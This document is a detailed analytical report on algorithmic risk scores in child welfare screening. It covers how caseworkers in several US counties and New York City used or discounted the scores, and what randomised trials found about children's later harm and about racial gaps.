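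Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score in the larger Colorado trial county, which Allegheny's research review identifies as Larimer. Teams with access could consult the score during their discussion, but no score triggered a default. A team could see a score of 20 and close the referral without overriding anything, so there is no override rate to calculate for Larimer.

### Keeping the score from investigators

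Once Allegheny County decides to investigate, nobody who handles the case afterward sees the score, including the courts. Screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they have little chance to discuss the score.

This is meant to keep the score from influencing the investigator's findings. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might search harder for danger or take ambiguous signs as proof. If a child were then removed, the removal would seem to confirm the prediction, and developers might later use it to train a new version of the model.

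The county has no comparison group of investigators who see the score, so nobody can tell how much difference this rule makes. Investigators may also know much of the family history behind the score, because child protection staff can look it up. But the rule makes other evidence easier to interpret. If investigators open cases more often after high-scoring referrals, seeing the scores cannot be the reason.

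The county has had doubts about the rule. In 2019 it wrote that far too many high-risk cases were still going without services or receiving poor triage after screening. It planned to explore letting managers use the score to set response times and staffing, or letting supervisors use it to check that investigations of high-risk cases were thorough. The rule was still in place in April 2024.

### New York City's second look

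New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a model called the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol since May 2018 to help select investigations for review, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's probability of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, then ranks the case by the highest of these probabilities. A quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year, and it takes those at the top of the list. Neither the unit's staff nor the investigators receive the scores.

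The city's report describes the review as a check for gaps in required documentation or practice, which the unit then asks the field office to correct. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist may also call an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives, referring the family to services or consulting the agency's lawyers. The agency doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its caseworkers when the software has flagged a case.

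In 2025, the agency retrained the model on investigations closed between 2012 and 2022 and began to include cases in CARES, its alternative to a traditional investigation. This update replaced an earlier model based on cases of severe harm from 2013 and 2014. The current model uses only the agency's own records, such as earlier investigations and time spent in foster care.

Even without seeing the scores, a reviewer who knows how the unit selects cases knows that every case on her desk ranked near the top. She could easily overestimate the danger. An internal audit of the earlier model, which The Markup obtained, found that its predictions of severe harm in hundreds of cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct", because such harm is so rare.

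In New York, workers neither accept nor reject a score, so there is no agreement rate. The tool can affect families only through the extra review, and the agency told The Markup that it had not studied how the review changes the outcome of a case. Its spokesperson said that designing such an experiment was not feasible, which is doubtful because the unit's limited capacity already creates a cut-off in the ranking. Investigations just above the cut-off should closely resemble those just below it, except that only those above it get a review. Comparing the two groups would show whether the review leads to more services, more removals or less abuse, at least for cases near the cut-off.

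In February 2025, the agency extended this approach to families who receive services meant to prevent foster care. Another model ranks these families about 100 days after services begin. Senior staff use the ranking to help decide which families' planning conferences should include one of the agency's own specialists.

### A number without reasons

The Douglas County tool showed teams the child's score on a dial and a chart of the predicted removal rate at each score. When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, a score below 9 corresponded to less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 corresponded to a 35 percent chance. A worker who assumed that a score of 20 meant near-certain removal could learn otherwise from the chart. Neither the dial nor the chart showed why a particular child had a high score, and Allegheny's coloured bar and labels don't show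 this either.

The software could easily give reasons for a child's total by listing the features that add most to it. But workers might mistake these features for causes of the danger, which the model's weights do not identify.

Allegheny trained its screeners and published the model's full list of variables. In a February 2017 survey, 94 percent of screeners said they understood what the score predicted and how to use it, and 89 percent said they understood the data behind it. But according to the county's 2024 review, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found in later interviews that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different information to work out what changed the score. Both findings may be right, because the survey measured how well screeners thought they understood the tool, and the county had changed the model since the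 survey.

Screeners were required to run the tool, but in the same 2017 survey only 39 percent said they always or almost always used the score to inform their recommendations. More than 60 percent rarely or never searched the records further after seeing a high score, mostly because they had already searched them or because the score drew on the same records.

In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it planned to train new screeners in the science behind the tool and to tell screeners when their overrides tended to improve or worsen decisions. It was also considering separate scores for different outcomes. The feedback on overrides could be especially useful because, before the county introduced the tool, screeners never learned what happened to the families whose referrals they had handled.

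## How do caseworkers reason about a score in practice?

The Douglas County transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed are the fullest record of caseworkers talking about risk scores. The county filmed 52 screening meetings soon after it introduced its model, but only 41 recordings saved properly. Those recordings cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could open the score.

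The teams first looked up the family's earlier contact with child protection and the parents' court records. Then they read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with the tool opened the score only after this discussion, and then made a final decision. Teams spent 12 minutes on a referral on average, including about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on the first discussion. Some referrals took one minute and others forty. The quick referrals were clear cases, such as a family with no record and an allegation well below the legal threshold. The evidence was usually ambiguous, for example because the caller had left out key details or the parents were fighting over custody.

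Every team member had attended a three-hour training session. The trainers explained that the model used past referrals and benefits records, but not the new report, and did not require any particular decision. Even so, some workers admitted they hadn't read the training materials, and some didn't know which records went into the score.

### Scores that agreed, and scores in the middle

When the score matched the team's view, workers noted the match and moved on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team.

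Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the teams because they had to choose between screening in and screening out, and a middling score favored neither. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, opened the score, found an 8, and concluded that the tool's assessment was as inconclusive as their own. A worker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

An 8, though, meant a less than 5 percent chance of removal, so it was not really neutral. A team that read the chart beside the score could have taken the 8 as mild reassurance, or agreed on a percentage above which it would normally investigate. The teams discussed only the score, and so did those in Larimer County, according to Grimon and Mills. They lost little by ignoring middling scores if the predicted chances differ only moderately in that part of the scale, as Eiermann and colleagues suggest.

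### Explaining a surprising score

Workers often guessed the score before opening it. In one meeting the guesses were 8 and 15, and the group settled on 8 after somebody described the family's history as "not too bad". When the actual score surprised them, teams usually looked for a reason the tool might be wrong and kept their decision.

Many of the reasons concerned the tool's reliance on the past. One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the concerns in the file were old and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother. A worker said the team would investigate regardless of the score. The worker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's long record, because the tool had no information about the injury.

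Workers also suspected that the tool gave some facts too much weight, especially parents' drinking. When a report alleged alcohol abuse but added that the parents had been sober for two weeks, the team attributed the high score to the alcohol. The new allegation could not have raised the score, although earlier records of alcohol abuse might have. Workers made a similar mistake about parents' criminal records, which they could see but the Douglas model does not use.

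Other explanations relied on things only the team knew. Workers justified screening out four referrals by noting that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. In another referral, they argued that the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight, while the new report concerned a step-parent.

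### The two decisions that changed

Of the two referrals in which a high score changed the decision, the first alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information. The team had decided to screen it out. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's lacerations. They might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its decision.

The second report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had screened it out because the child already had another open referral. When the score came back as 20, one worker was no longer comfortable with screening it out and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team wrote to the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation of both. Workers had set aside other scores because the family was already in contact with the agency, but they did not do so for a 20 combined with an allegation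 of sexual abuse.

Each score led workers to reconsider a weakness in a case that they had already discussed, but gave them no new facts about the child. Both times, the workers moved towards investigation, which fits the slight rise in screen-ins of high-risk referrals in the county's randomised trial.

The study is too small to show how rare such changes are. If teams could see the score for about half of the 207 referrals, the two changes make up about 2 percent of those decisions. A study of that size could produce this result by chance even if the true rate were as high as 7 percent. The transcripts also include only the changes that somebody talked about. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out "because of the score", and a worker with the same worry might choose differently from the start without saying so.

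The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, so they may have shown more independence than usual or paid more attention to the score. But they did not know the research questions, and their small talk about personal interests suggests that they spoke fairly freely. The bigger limitation is that the study covered only one county, when the tool was new. Douglas County has since updated the model, and its teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic.

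### No link between scores and decisions

Eiermann and colleagues expected that if teams explained away the scores they disliked, scores and decisions would not be clearly related. They tested this with a logistic regression of screening decisions on scores, which gave a coefficient of −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each additional point therefore lowered the estimated odds by about 2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

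The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. At the upper end, the odds of an investigation would be three times as high for a child with the highest score, 20, as for a child with the lowest, 1.

Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that the scores had no influence, because the regression measures only a form of agreement between scores and decisions. Finding the effect of access requires comparing this relationship between teams with and without the tool. Grimon and Mills made that comparison in Larimer County. Among teams that could not see the score, the screen-in rate was nearly the same at every score, and it changed little among teams that could. In that county, then, the link cannot be missing because caseworkers explained scores away. One likely reason is that the agency had often visited the high-scoring families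 recently. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year.

### Guesswork in Allegheny County

Allegheny's screeners had worked with their tool for much longer, about five years, when Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The screeners too had made a game of predicting the score. They discussed surprising scores across their desks, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

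They learned from this that repeated referrals and very young children raise the score. They also thought that every additional person on a referral raises it. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model's weight for the number of children is negative. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect, then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case and watched the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun without any visible change in the inputs. Experiences like this made some of them distrust the tool altogether.

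The county published the model's documentation but deliberately told screeners little about how the model works. The model's designers feared that screeners would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Even so, one worker who believed that the type of allegation affected the score avoided entering too many allegations when they might raise it unfairly.

Screeners wanted to know which people on a referral had raised the score and by how much. Some asked to see the few most important factors, or to remove one factor and see how the score changed. Such explanations would have helped in a case where the tool gave a high score mainly because the file included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener happened to know this, and staff overrode the score. But an explanation can also give a worker who simply dislikes a score a reason to reject it, because almost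 any list of factors will contain one that looks irrelevant to the family.

Like the Douglas teams, Allegheny's screeners mostly disregarded middling scores, roughly 10 to 14. They differed in how they used high ones. All the supervisors and several screeners said the score helped them when they were unsure, and one supervisor said a high score settled a doubtful case in favour of investigation.

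### Pressure to agree

Allegheny's staff had reasons other than trust to follow the score. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody knew what rate was acceptable, but several screeners and supervisors felt they had overridden it too often in some months. Some admitted that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment.

Staff found it tedious to write a justification for each override. These justifications were also supposed to help improve the tool, but staff who got a reply often found it dismissive. One said, "we are told why we're wrong". Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up on changing it.

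Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction. Investigators complained when they received cases that looked harmless, and supervisors could not easily explain why they had sent these cases because investigators don't see the score. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of two algorithms at a Wisconsin agency, also examines how legislative and organisational pressures shape their use.

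All this makes it hard to rely on workers' own accounts of how scores affect them. One Allegheny screener said that the score had never changed her recommendation. But while researchers were watching, she switched a recommendation from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level that triggered the default. The researchers watched screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, so one reversal is weak evidence of how common this is. Still, it shows that people can underestimate a score's influence on them, and that an agency can create pressure to agree with a score even in cases its rules don't cover.

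### Extra information or a first impression?

A caseworker who gives reasons for discounting a score may be using information that the tool lacks, or may be defending a decision they have already made. These explanations can sound the same in a meeting, even though they should lead to different decisions.

In Douglas County, a child with a score of 20 has a 35 percent chance of removal, and a child with a score of 8 has a chance of just under 5 percent. New reports on two such children might contain the same reassuring fact, one that is only a quarter as common among children who are later removed as among the others. If the fact means the same in both families, each child's odds of removal fall to a quarter of what they were. The first child's chance falls from 35 to about 12 percent, and the second child's from just under 5 to about 1 percent. A team that uses the fact well will worry less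 about the first child than the score suggests, but still much more than about the second. Treating the two children alike would ignore the information in the score.

By this standard, some of the explanations in Douglas County were good. The injured child's wounds and the step-parent were described in the new report, and the model had no information about either. The age of the concerns was a weaker reason for closing the referral that scored 19. The score was based on those old records, and it was high because many children with similar records had later been removed. Setting the records aside discards that evidence unless something has changed in the family. In another referral that scored 19, for suspected neglect, a worker noted that nobody had said the child was malnourished, and that he had soap and had got home from school. The model did not have these facts, but they were only mildly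 reassuring, since a caller may not know whether a child is going hungry.

A screener who misunderstands how the tool works can still make a sound decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the same fieldwork as Kawakami and colleagues, describes a screener who wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody. That was a good reason to doubt that an investigation would help, whatever had produced the score. Some screeners also objected to the outcome that the model predicts, because they wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One pointed out that children often enter foster care after a conflict with their parents, without any abuse. A screener with this objection can accept that a score is accurate and still give it little weight.

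Nobody questioned scores that agreed with the team's view. This looks defensive, because if the tool relies too much on family history, it does so whether or not it supports the team. There is also an innocent explanation. A team that has decided to investigate and then sees a score of 19 would investigate even if it ignored the score, so discussing the tool's faults wouldn't change the decision. The danger is that the team becomes overconfident, because a high score that only repeats the family history the team has just read adds little to the case for investigating.

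The transcripts don't show what later happened to the children, so they cannot settle whether departing from the score improves decisions. Evidence from other counties is mixed. In Larimer County, teams with the tool did not follow the scores either, but they identified children at greater risk of harm, and their notes suggest that they paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in the home. Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams' decisions in the western county they studied predicted later removals poorly compared with the score. They conclude that departing from the score makes sense when the new report adds something important, and otherwise tends to make decisions worse. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been more accurate than the workers using it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities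 in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), their follow-up, reversed that result, and they no longer draw a conclusion either way.

Timing may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado trial counties. Larimer's teams opened the score after hearing the new report but before deliberating, so they had less of a position to defend than Douglas County's teams, who had already reached a view. But the counties also differ in other ways. An agency could learn more by having teams write down a provisional decision and their reasons before opening the score. Reasons recorded then could not have been invented to explain the score away, and the agency could later check whether children fared worse when teams gave their reasons only after seeing the score.

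## How did children fare better in a Colorado trial when workers did not follow the scores?

Teams in Larimer County, Colorado, investigated about the same share of families whether or not they could see the risk score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring ones. Yet the children whose scores they could see later had fewer hospital visits of the kind associated with maltreatment. Grimon and Mills, who designed the trial, think the tool changed which children the teams picked at any given score. Suppose a team receives two referrals that both score 19 and investigates one. If the tool leads the team to choose a child with a fresh injury over a child whose parents' troubles are years old, the team still investigates half the referrals at that score, but the child in more danger gets the visit. The evidence that something like this happened is fairly good, but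 the evidence about why is much weaker.

### Random access, household by household

The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Three or four teams of about six people met each weekday morning and looked up each family in the tool. It showed each child's score for roughly half of the households, and the teams knew that these were chosen at random. Their decisions had to be unanimous.

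A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. The average child appeared on slightly more than two referrals, so if the trial had randomised each referral separately, teams would have seen scores for many control-group children at a later one. That would have made any difference in the two groups' health harder to detect. Families in this system often split up and recombine, so the software randomised mothers and gave each child the mother's assignment.

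Before March 2021, a software error overwrote some group assignments, and the researchers dropped the 238 children affected. The fix caused another error in families with no recorded mother. The software now assigned each sibling separately, then put the whole family in the treated group if any sibling was assigned to it. Three such siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of being in the control group, instead of one in two. Assignment was still random among sibling groups of the same size, so the analysis adjusts for the number of siblings in these families.

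The researchers excluded 2,171 of the 6,852 children who got their first score during the trial. The largest exclusions were 836 children whose referrals never went to a regular team meeting and 603 who lived with someone already in the trial. The remaining groups look comparable. A joint test of characteristics recorded before the trial, including earlier hospital visits, showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.752).

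Teams wrote down the score for 73 percent of the treated children, so they consulted the tool for at least that share. The main results are estimates of the effect of having access to the tool.

### What stayed the same

The agency screened in about 30 percent of the children. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the tool changed that share by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could be a rise or fall of up to about 4 points. They also found no measurable change in the amount of services or the length of the discussions.

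Access to the tool did not strengthen the link between scores and investigations either. Among children not recorded as Black, each extra point on the score raised the probability of an investigation by about 0.4 percentage points without the tool and by almost nothing with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The only shift the researchers noticed was that teams with the tool opened somewhat more prevention cases, a gentler form of help, for low-scoring children and fewer for high-scoring ones. This is unlikely to explain the better health, because the high-scoring children had the most harm to prevent.

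An evaluator who had only the agency's decisions would probably have concluded that the tool did nothing.

### Fewer visits to hospital

The researchers built the harm index from statewide hospital records, counting six kinds of visit: urgent visits, injuries, emergencies that routine care could have prevented (such as some asthma attacks), exposure to drugs or other substances, intentional injuries, and diagnosed maltreatment. They weighted each kind equally and scaled the index to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the control group. They left out the first 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

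Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with a 95 percent confidence interval that barely excludes zero (about −0.099 to −0.001). Injury visits fell by 0.034 per child, or 21 percent (p = 0.068), but the interval runs from a fall of about 44 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The central estimate amounts to about 88 fewer injury visits among the roughly 2,580 treated children. The drop in the index is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

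Parents might have avoided hospitals for fear of another report, which would lower the index without making any child safer. If so, less urgent hospital visits should have fallen too. They rose by an estimated 4 percent, but the standard error was about 16 percent, so a sizeable fall is still possible. The treated children did not seem to benefit at the expense of the control group, whose children did no worse on days when teams could see more scores.

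The average probably reflects a large effect on a few children and little or none on the rest. Grimon and Mills' January 2025 draft limited the hospital analysis to 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year. In that analysis, 1.6 percent of the control group were in the worst 1 percent of the harm index, compared with about 0.5 percent of the treated group, a difference of about 20 children. Children in this extreme group were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. If the 20 would otherwise have averaged between 5 and 6 standard deviations above the mean, they would account for the draft's whole average effect. On an index that records only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the fall was smaller, at 0.038, and not statistically significant.

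The draft's estimate of the tool's financial value depends on the same 20 children. If maltreatment costs $250,000 per child over a lifetime, preventing 20 cases would save $5 million, compared with about $280,000 to develop the tool and run it for two years.

### What the closed cases reveal

Less harm could mean that the teams chose better or that investigators and social workers did better work afterwards. To separate the two, Grimon and Mills looked at the children the teams had screened out. No investigator visited their families in response to the referral, so better investigations could not have made these children safer.

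Imagine 1,000 children in each group, of whom 100 will come to harm unless the agency steps in. Random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. Each group's teams screen in 300 children, and the results might look like this:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Endangered children screened in | 30 | 44 |
| Endangered children screened out | 70 | 56 |
| All children screened out | 700 | 700 |
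| Later harm among those screened out | 10% | 8% |

Researchers can observe only the last two rows. Both groups have the same number of endangered children, so the teams with the tool, which had 14 fewer of them among closed cases, must have had 14 more among investigated ones. These teams made better choices about which families to investigate, even though they investigated no more of them.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, teams must screen in about the same number of children with and without the tool. Otherwise, the closed cases could be safer simply because there were fewer of them. Second, the agency must treat screened-out families alike in both groups, including in the voluntary services it offers and in how it responds if somebody reports them again. The researchers found no measurable difference in investigations or services. When they excluded children whom a team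 screened in later in the trial, the result was similar but less precise.

In the January 2025 draft, screened-out children in the treated group scored 0.074 standard deviations lower on an index of later harm than those in the control group (standard error 0.039, p-value about 0.06). This borderline result is the best single piece of evidence for better selection.

The draft's figures also imply a surprisingly large benefit from investigations. Screened-out children made up 69 percent of the sample, so they account for 0.051 of the overall fall of 0.061. The children whom teams screened in with the tool therefore ended up only about 0.03 better off than those screened in without it. But if the tool improved selection as much as the estimate suggests, the children screened in with it also faced about 0.17 more harm at the start. Investigations and the services that followed would have had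 to prevent about 0.2 standard deviations more harm per child than they did in the control group. That is around two fifths of the gap between foster children and the others. This is a lot to expect from a process that seldom ends in removal, so the true improvement in selection may well be smaller than the estimate.

### Injuries found at the door

Other evidence in the January 2025 draft suggests that the tool helped teams choose which children to investigate. Investigators recorded existing injuries in about 11 percent of the children whom teams screened in with the tool, compared with 6 percent of those screened in without it. The difference of 5.1 percentage points has a standard error of 2.1. This evidence is persuasive because it comes from different people and records than the hospital results, and because the agency did not show investigators the scores. Some investigators may have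 searched harder for injuries after reading the team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no such case.

The researchers also checked hospital visits in the 180 days before the referral, which the teams could not see. Without the tool, among children scoring 16 to 20, those screened in had 0.22 standard deviations less past harm than those screened out, so the teams had apparently been choosing the wrong children. With the tool, the two groups had about the same amount of past harm. The change has a p-value of about 0.07 and was measured only for roughly the highest-scoring quarter of the children, because the others had too few earlier visits to compare.

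For a broader measure, the researchers fitted their own model to predict each child's future harm index from family history, demographics, earlier hospital visits and some features of the referral. When workers had access to the tool, the predicted harm of the children they screened in, relative to those they screened out, was 0.116 standard deviations higher than when they did not (standard error 0.044). This is the statistically strongest result, but it concerns predicted rather than actual harm.

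### How might a score help without being followed?

Grimon and Mills describe the teams' task with a simple model. A child has a true risk r, and the team gets a noisy impression of it, m = r + ε. A sensible team knows that its impressions are unreliable and moves them towards the average risk α:

estimated risk = (1 − γ)α + γm

γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε))

Here V is variance. The noisier the impression, the smaller γ becomes, and the more the team treats every child as average. The variance of the team's remaining error is V(r)V(ε) / (V(r) + V(ε)). If V(r) and V(ε) are both 1, this equals 0.50, and halving V(ε) reduces it to 0.33. In a group of children where V(r) is 2, the same change in V(ε) produces a larger reduction, from 0.67 to 0.40.

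In this model, a score can benefit teams by helping them interpret everything else they know, even if they do not screen in more high-scoring children. For example, a team that no longer has to work out how bad a long record is might focus on what the caller has just reported. But the researchers assume that the tool reduces noise, and they cannot tell from the model how it does so.

The researchers looked for evidence in the notes that teams typed during meetings. Automated searches for distinctive phrases and topics found nothing, so they chose word categories based on their theory. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings, other children or custody more often, by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059). They also used more words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", by 4.3 points (p = 0.039), mainly for children whose scores were in the top three fifths.

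These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The differences are small, and the researchers picked the categories after other methods had failed. The tool's display may also explain some of the differences. It lists a separate score for every child on the referral, so a note-taker who records a family's scores as 8, 2 and 1 has an obvious reason to mention the siblings.

The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. The January 2025 draft gives these estimates:

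| Type of case | Share of children | Change in harm index with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | −0.135 |
| Notes express no uncertainty | 48% | +0.018 |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.123 |
| Shorter discussion | 73% | −0.017 |
| Relevant hospital visit in previous 180 days | 16% | −0.367 |
| No such visit | 84% | −0.005 |

The researchers interpret this as a sign that the tool freed the teams' attention when a decision was mentally demanding. That is plausible for cases with uncertain notes or long discussions. It is less convincing for children with recent hospital visits, because the teams could not see hospital records and those cases may not have seemed complicated. In the control group, children with a recent visit later had a harm index 0.65 standard deviations higher than the others, so there was more harm to prevent. Children with a recent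 visit made up a sixth of the sample and account for nearly all of the average effect.

Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think about family history, so a reminder might have worked as well as a score. Opening the tool cannot explain the result, because control-group teams also opened it and saw no score. A trial with a third group, whose screen showed a standard prompt to consider every child and any recent change at home, could separate the effect of a reminder from that of the score.

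### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The model's predictions are informative, and the teams did not follow them, so perhaps the county should let the model decide. The trial had no group in which it did, because state law requires some investigations of low-scoring children and forbids others of high-scoring ones. Instead, Grimon and Mills used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had screened in the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Each child falls into one of four cells:

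| | Algorithm would screen in | Algorithm would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team screened in | Use the observed harm | Use the observed harm, assuming that closing the case would have done no damage |
| Team screened out | Subtract an assumed benefit R, but never go below zero hospital visits | Use the observed harm |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the algorithm, because the calculation ignores the loss to a child whom an investigator protected but whose case the algorithm would have closed. Nobody knows R, the benefit of an investigation, so the researchers tried values from 0 to 4 standard deviations and considered anything above 1 unrealistic.

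For values of R below 1, the children whose teams had the tool did better than this favourable estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. For larger values, the outcomes were similar. The trial therefore does not prove that teams with the tool do better than the algorithm alone, but it does make large gains from letting the algorithm decide look unlikely.

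Even that conclusion depends on how R works. The calculation gives every child the same benefit, down to a minimum of no relevant visits. Many children had no such visits, so they cannot improve, while a child 10 standard deviations above the mean improves only to 9.5 if R is 0.5. In reality, an investigation might prevent almost all the harm to a severely abused child and do nothing for most others. The researchers call their estimate a best case, but it would understate the benefit if the algorithm found more of the severely abused children than the teams did.

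The researchers also considered a rule closer to Allegheny County's, with mandatory investigation for the highest scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose cases the teams closed had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, so such a rule might have protected some of them. With the tool, the teams closed about as many of these cases, but later harm was 0.44 standard deviations lower (p = 0.071). A mandatory rule would then have gained little and increased the total number of investigations by a fifth.

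The children at greatest risk may not always be those whom an investigation helps most, which would make this result easier to reconcile with the model's accuracy. For example, a family may score 20 because the agency already knows it well and has tried everything it can offer. The researchers suggest that the teams may have chosen partly by how much a visit would help. Haim and Vaithianathan judged decisions by how well they predict removals, and a team choosing by benefit would do badly on that measure even if it chose well.

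### Differences between groups of children

In the control group, Hispanic children, girls and children from families that received food stamps had significantly higher harm indices than other children. The estimated gap for Black children was larger still but very imprecise. Access to the tool reduced these four gaps by an estimated 55 to 82 percent. None of the reductions was statistically significant on its own, with p-values from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children.

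In the January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills reported a joint test that rejected the hypothesis that no gap changed, with a p-value below 0.001. They have since corrected that test. Combining the four separate p-values in the February 2026 version as if they were independent gives a p-value of about 0.14. The four tests are not quite independent, since a girl can also be Hispanic, but this is much weaker evidence than the draft reported.

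The effect on investigations of Black children was larger. In the control group, teams investigated about 69 percent of Black children with below-median scores and 27 percent of other children with below-median scores. With the tool, the figures were about 32 and 30 percent. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group compared had 23 children. The result also depends on splitting the children at the median score. When the researchers used the full scale from 1 to 20, as they had preregistered, the estimated reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. Across all scores, the racial gap in investigations fell by 13 percentage points, which was also not significant.

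Estimating the effect of using the algorithm alone requires fewer assumptions here, because it depends only on which children would have been investigated. Screening in the highest-scoring 30 percent would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out without the tool. The teams' reluctance to follow the scores probably kept the tool from widening these gaps.

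### Revisions and remaining doubts

The main health estimates have become smaller as the paper has changed:

| | January 2025 draft | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| Kinds of visit in the harm index | 5 | 6 |
| Change in the harm index | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| Change in injury visits | −29% | −21% |

The draft had left out children referred after the trial's first year, because there were few months of hospital records for them before the county made the tool available for everyone. This exclusion was reasonable, but the researchers had not planned it in advance. The 21 percent figure is more trustworthy because it includes all the children, which removes one choice that could have made the effect look larger. The older figure still appears in some places, for example in the EconPapers abstract of Grimon and Mills' paper.

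In an even earlier version, teams with the tool surprisingly seemed to investigate fewer high-scoring children, relative to low-scoring ones, than teams without it (p = 0.098). That analysis included 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. The researchers confirmed this from the meeting notes and excluded the children, and the finding disappeared. Excluding them makes sense because the tool could not have affected those decisions. On average, including them should have diluted a real effect, not created one, so the original result was most likely due to chance.

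The hospital analysis was only partly planned in advance. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, originally listed many outcomes, including broken bones, vaccinations, truancy and test scores, each at seven intervals from one month to three years. The researchers added their main plans for analysing the hospital records and discussion notes on 22 September 2022, six months after the trial ended. Grimon and Mills, in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, had already presented preliminary results on decisions halfway through the trial. But they had not yet received the hospital records, so they could not have chosen the hospital outcomes to fit the results.

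The researchers did not specify in advance how to combine the kinds of visit into an index. Several other ways of combining them give similar results, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked a lucky formula. They also had not planned to compare girls with boys. The p-values of 0.046 and 0.068 are close to the usual limit, so small choices in the analysis matter. For example, 80 children moved from the control group to the treated group during the trial, after the March 2021 repair. Under the extreme assumption that children whose status changed had no relevant hospital visits, the effect on the index falls to 0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.10.

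The agency's records neither confirm nor contradict the improvement in health. In the control group, 61 percent of children were referred again, and the tool lowered that share by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It raised the share removed from home by an estimated 0.3 points from a base of 3.5 percent, with a standard error of 0.7. Better selection could reduce removals by stopping abuse early or increase them by finding more children in danger, so the lack of a clear change in removals is weak evidence either way. A clear drop in repeat referrals would have been stronger support for the health finding.

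The tool's developers carried out the randomisation, and the trial belonged to a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. But Grimon and Mills were not among the developers, and the hospital records came from an independent source. A bigger concern is that the result may not hold elsewhere. Larimer is wealthier than average, 92 percent of its residents are white, and its screen-in rate is well below the national rate. Its workers decided in groups, knew what the model left out, and had helped to design the tool. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that supervisors in Northampton County used a score more directly and placed more of the highest-scoring children in foster care.

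## What did the other trials and natural experiments find?

In Larimer County, access to the tool seems to have protected some children even though the teams did not follow the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a 2026 working paper by E. Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, where supervisors did act on high scores. Researchers elsewhere found smaller or less certain changes. Some of the differences probably come from how each agency uses its tool, and some from chance and weak study designs.

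### Supervisors who acted on high scores

The Northampton trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. For a random share of the referrals, they received a risk score alongside the usual case records. When they had the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care and more received services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

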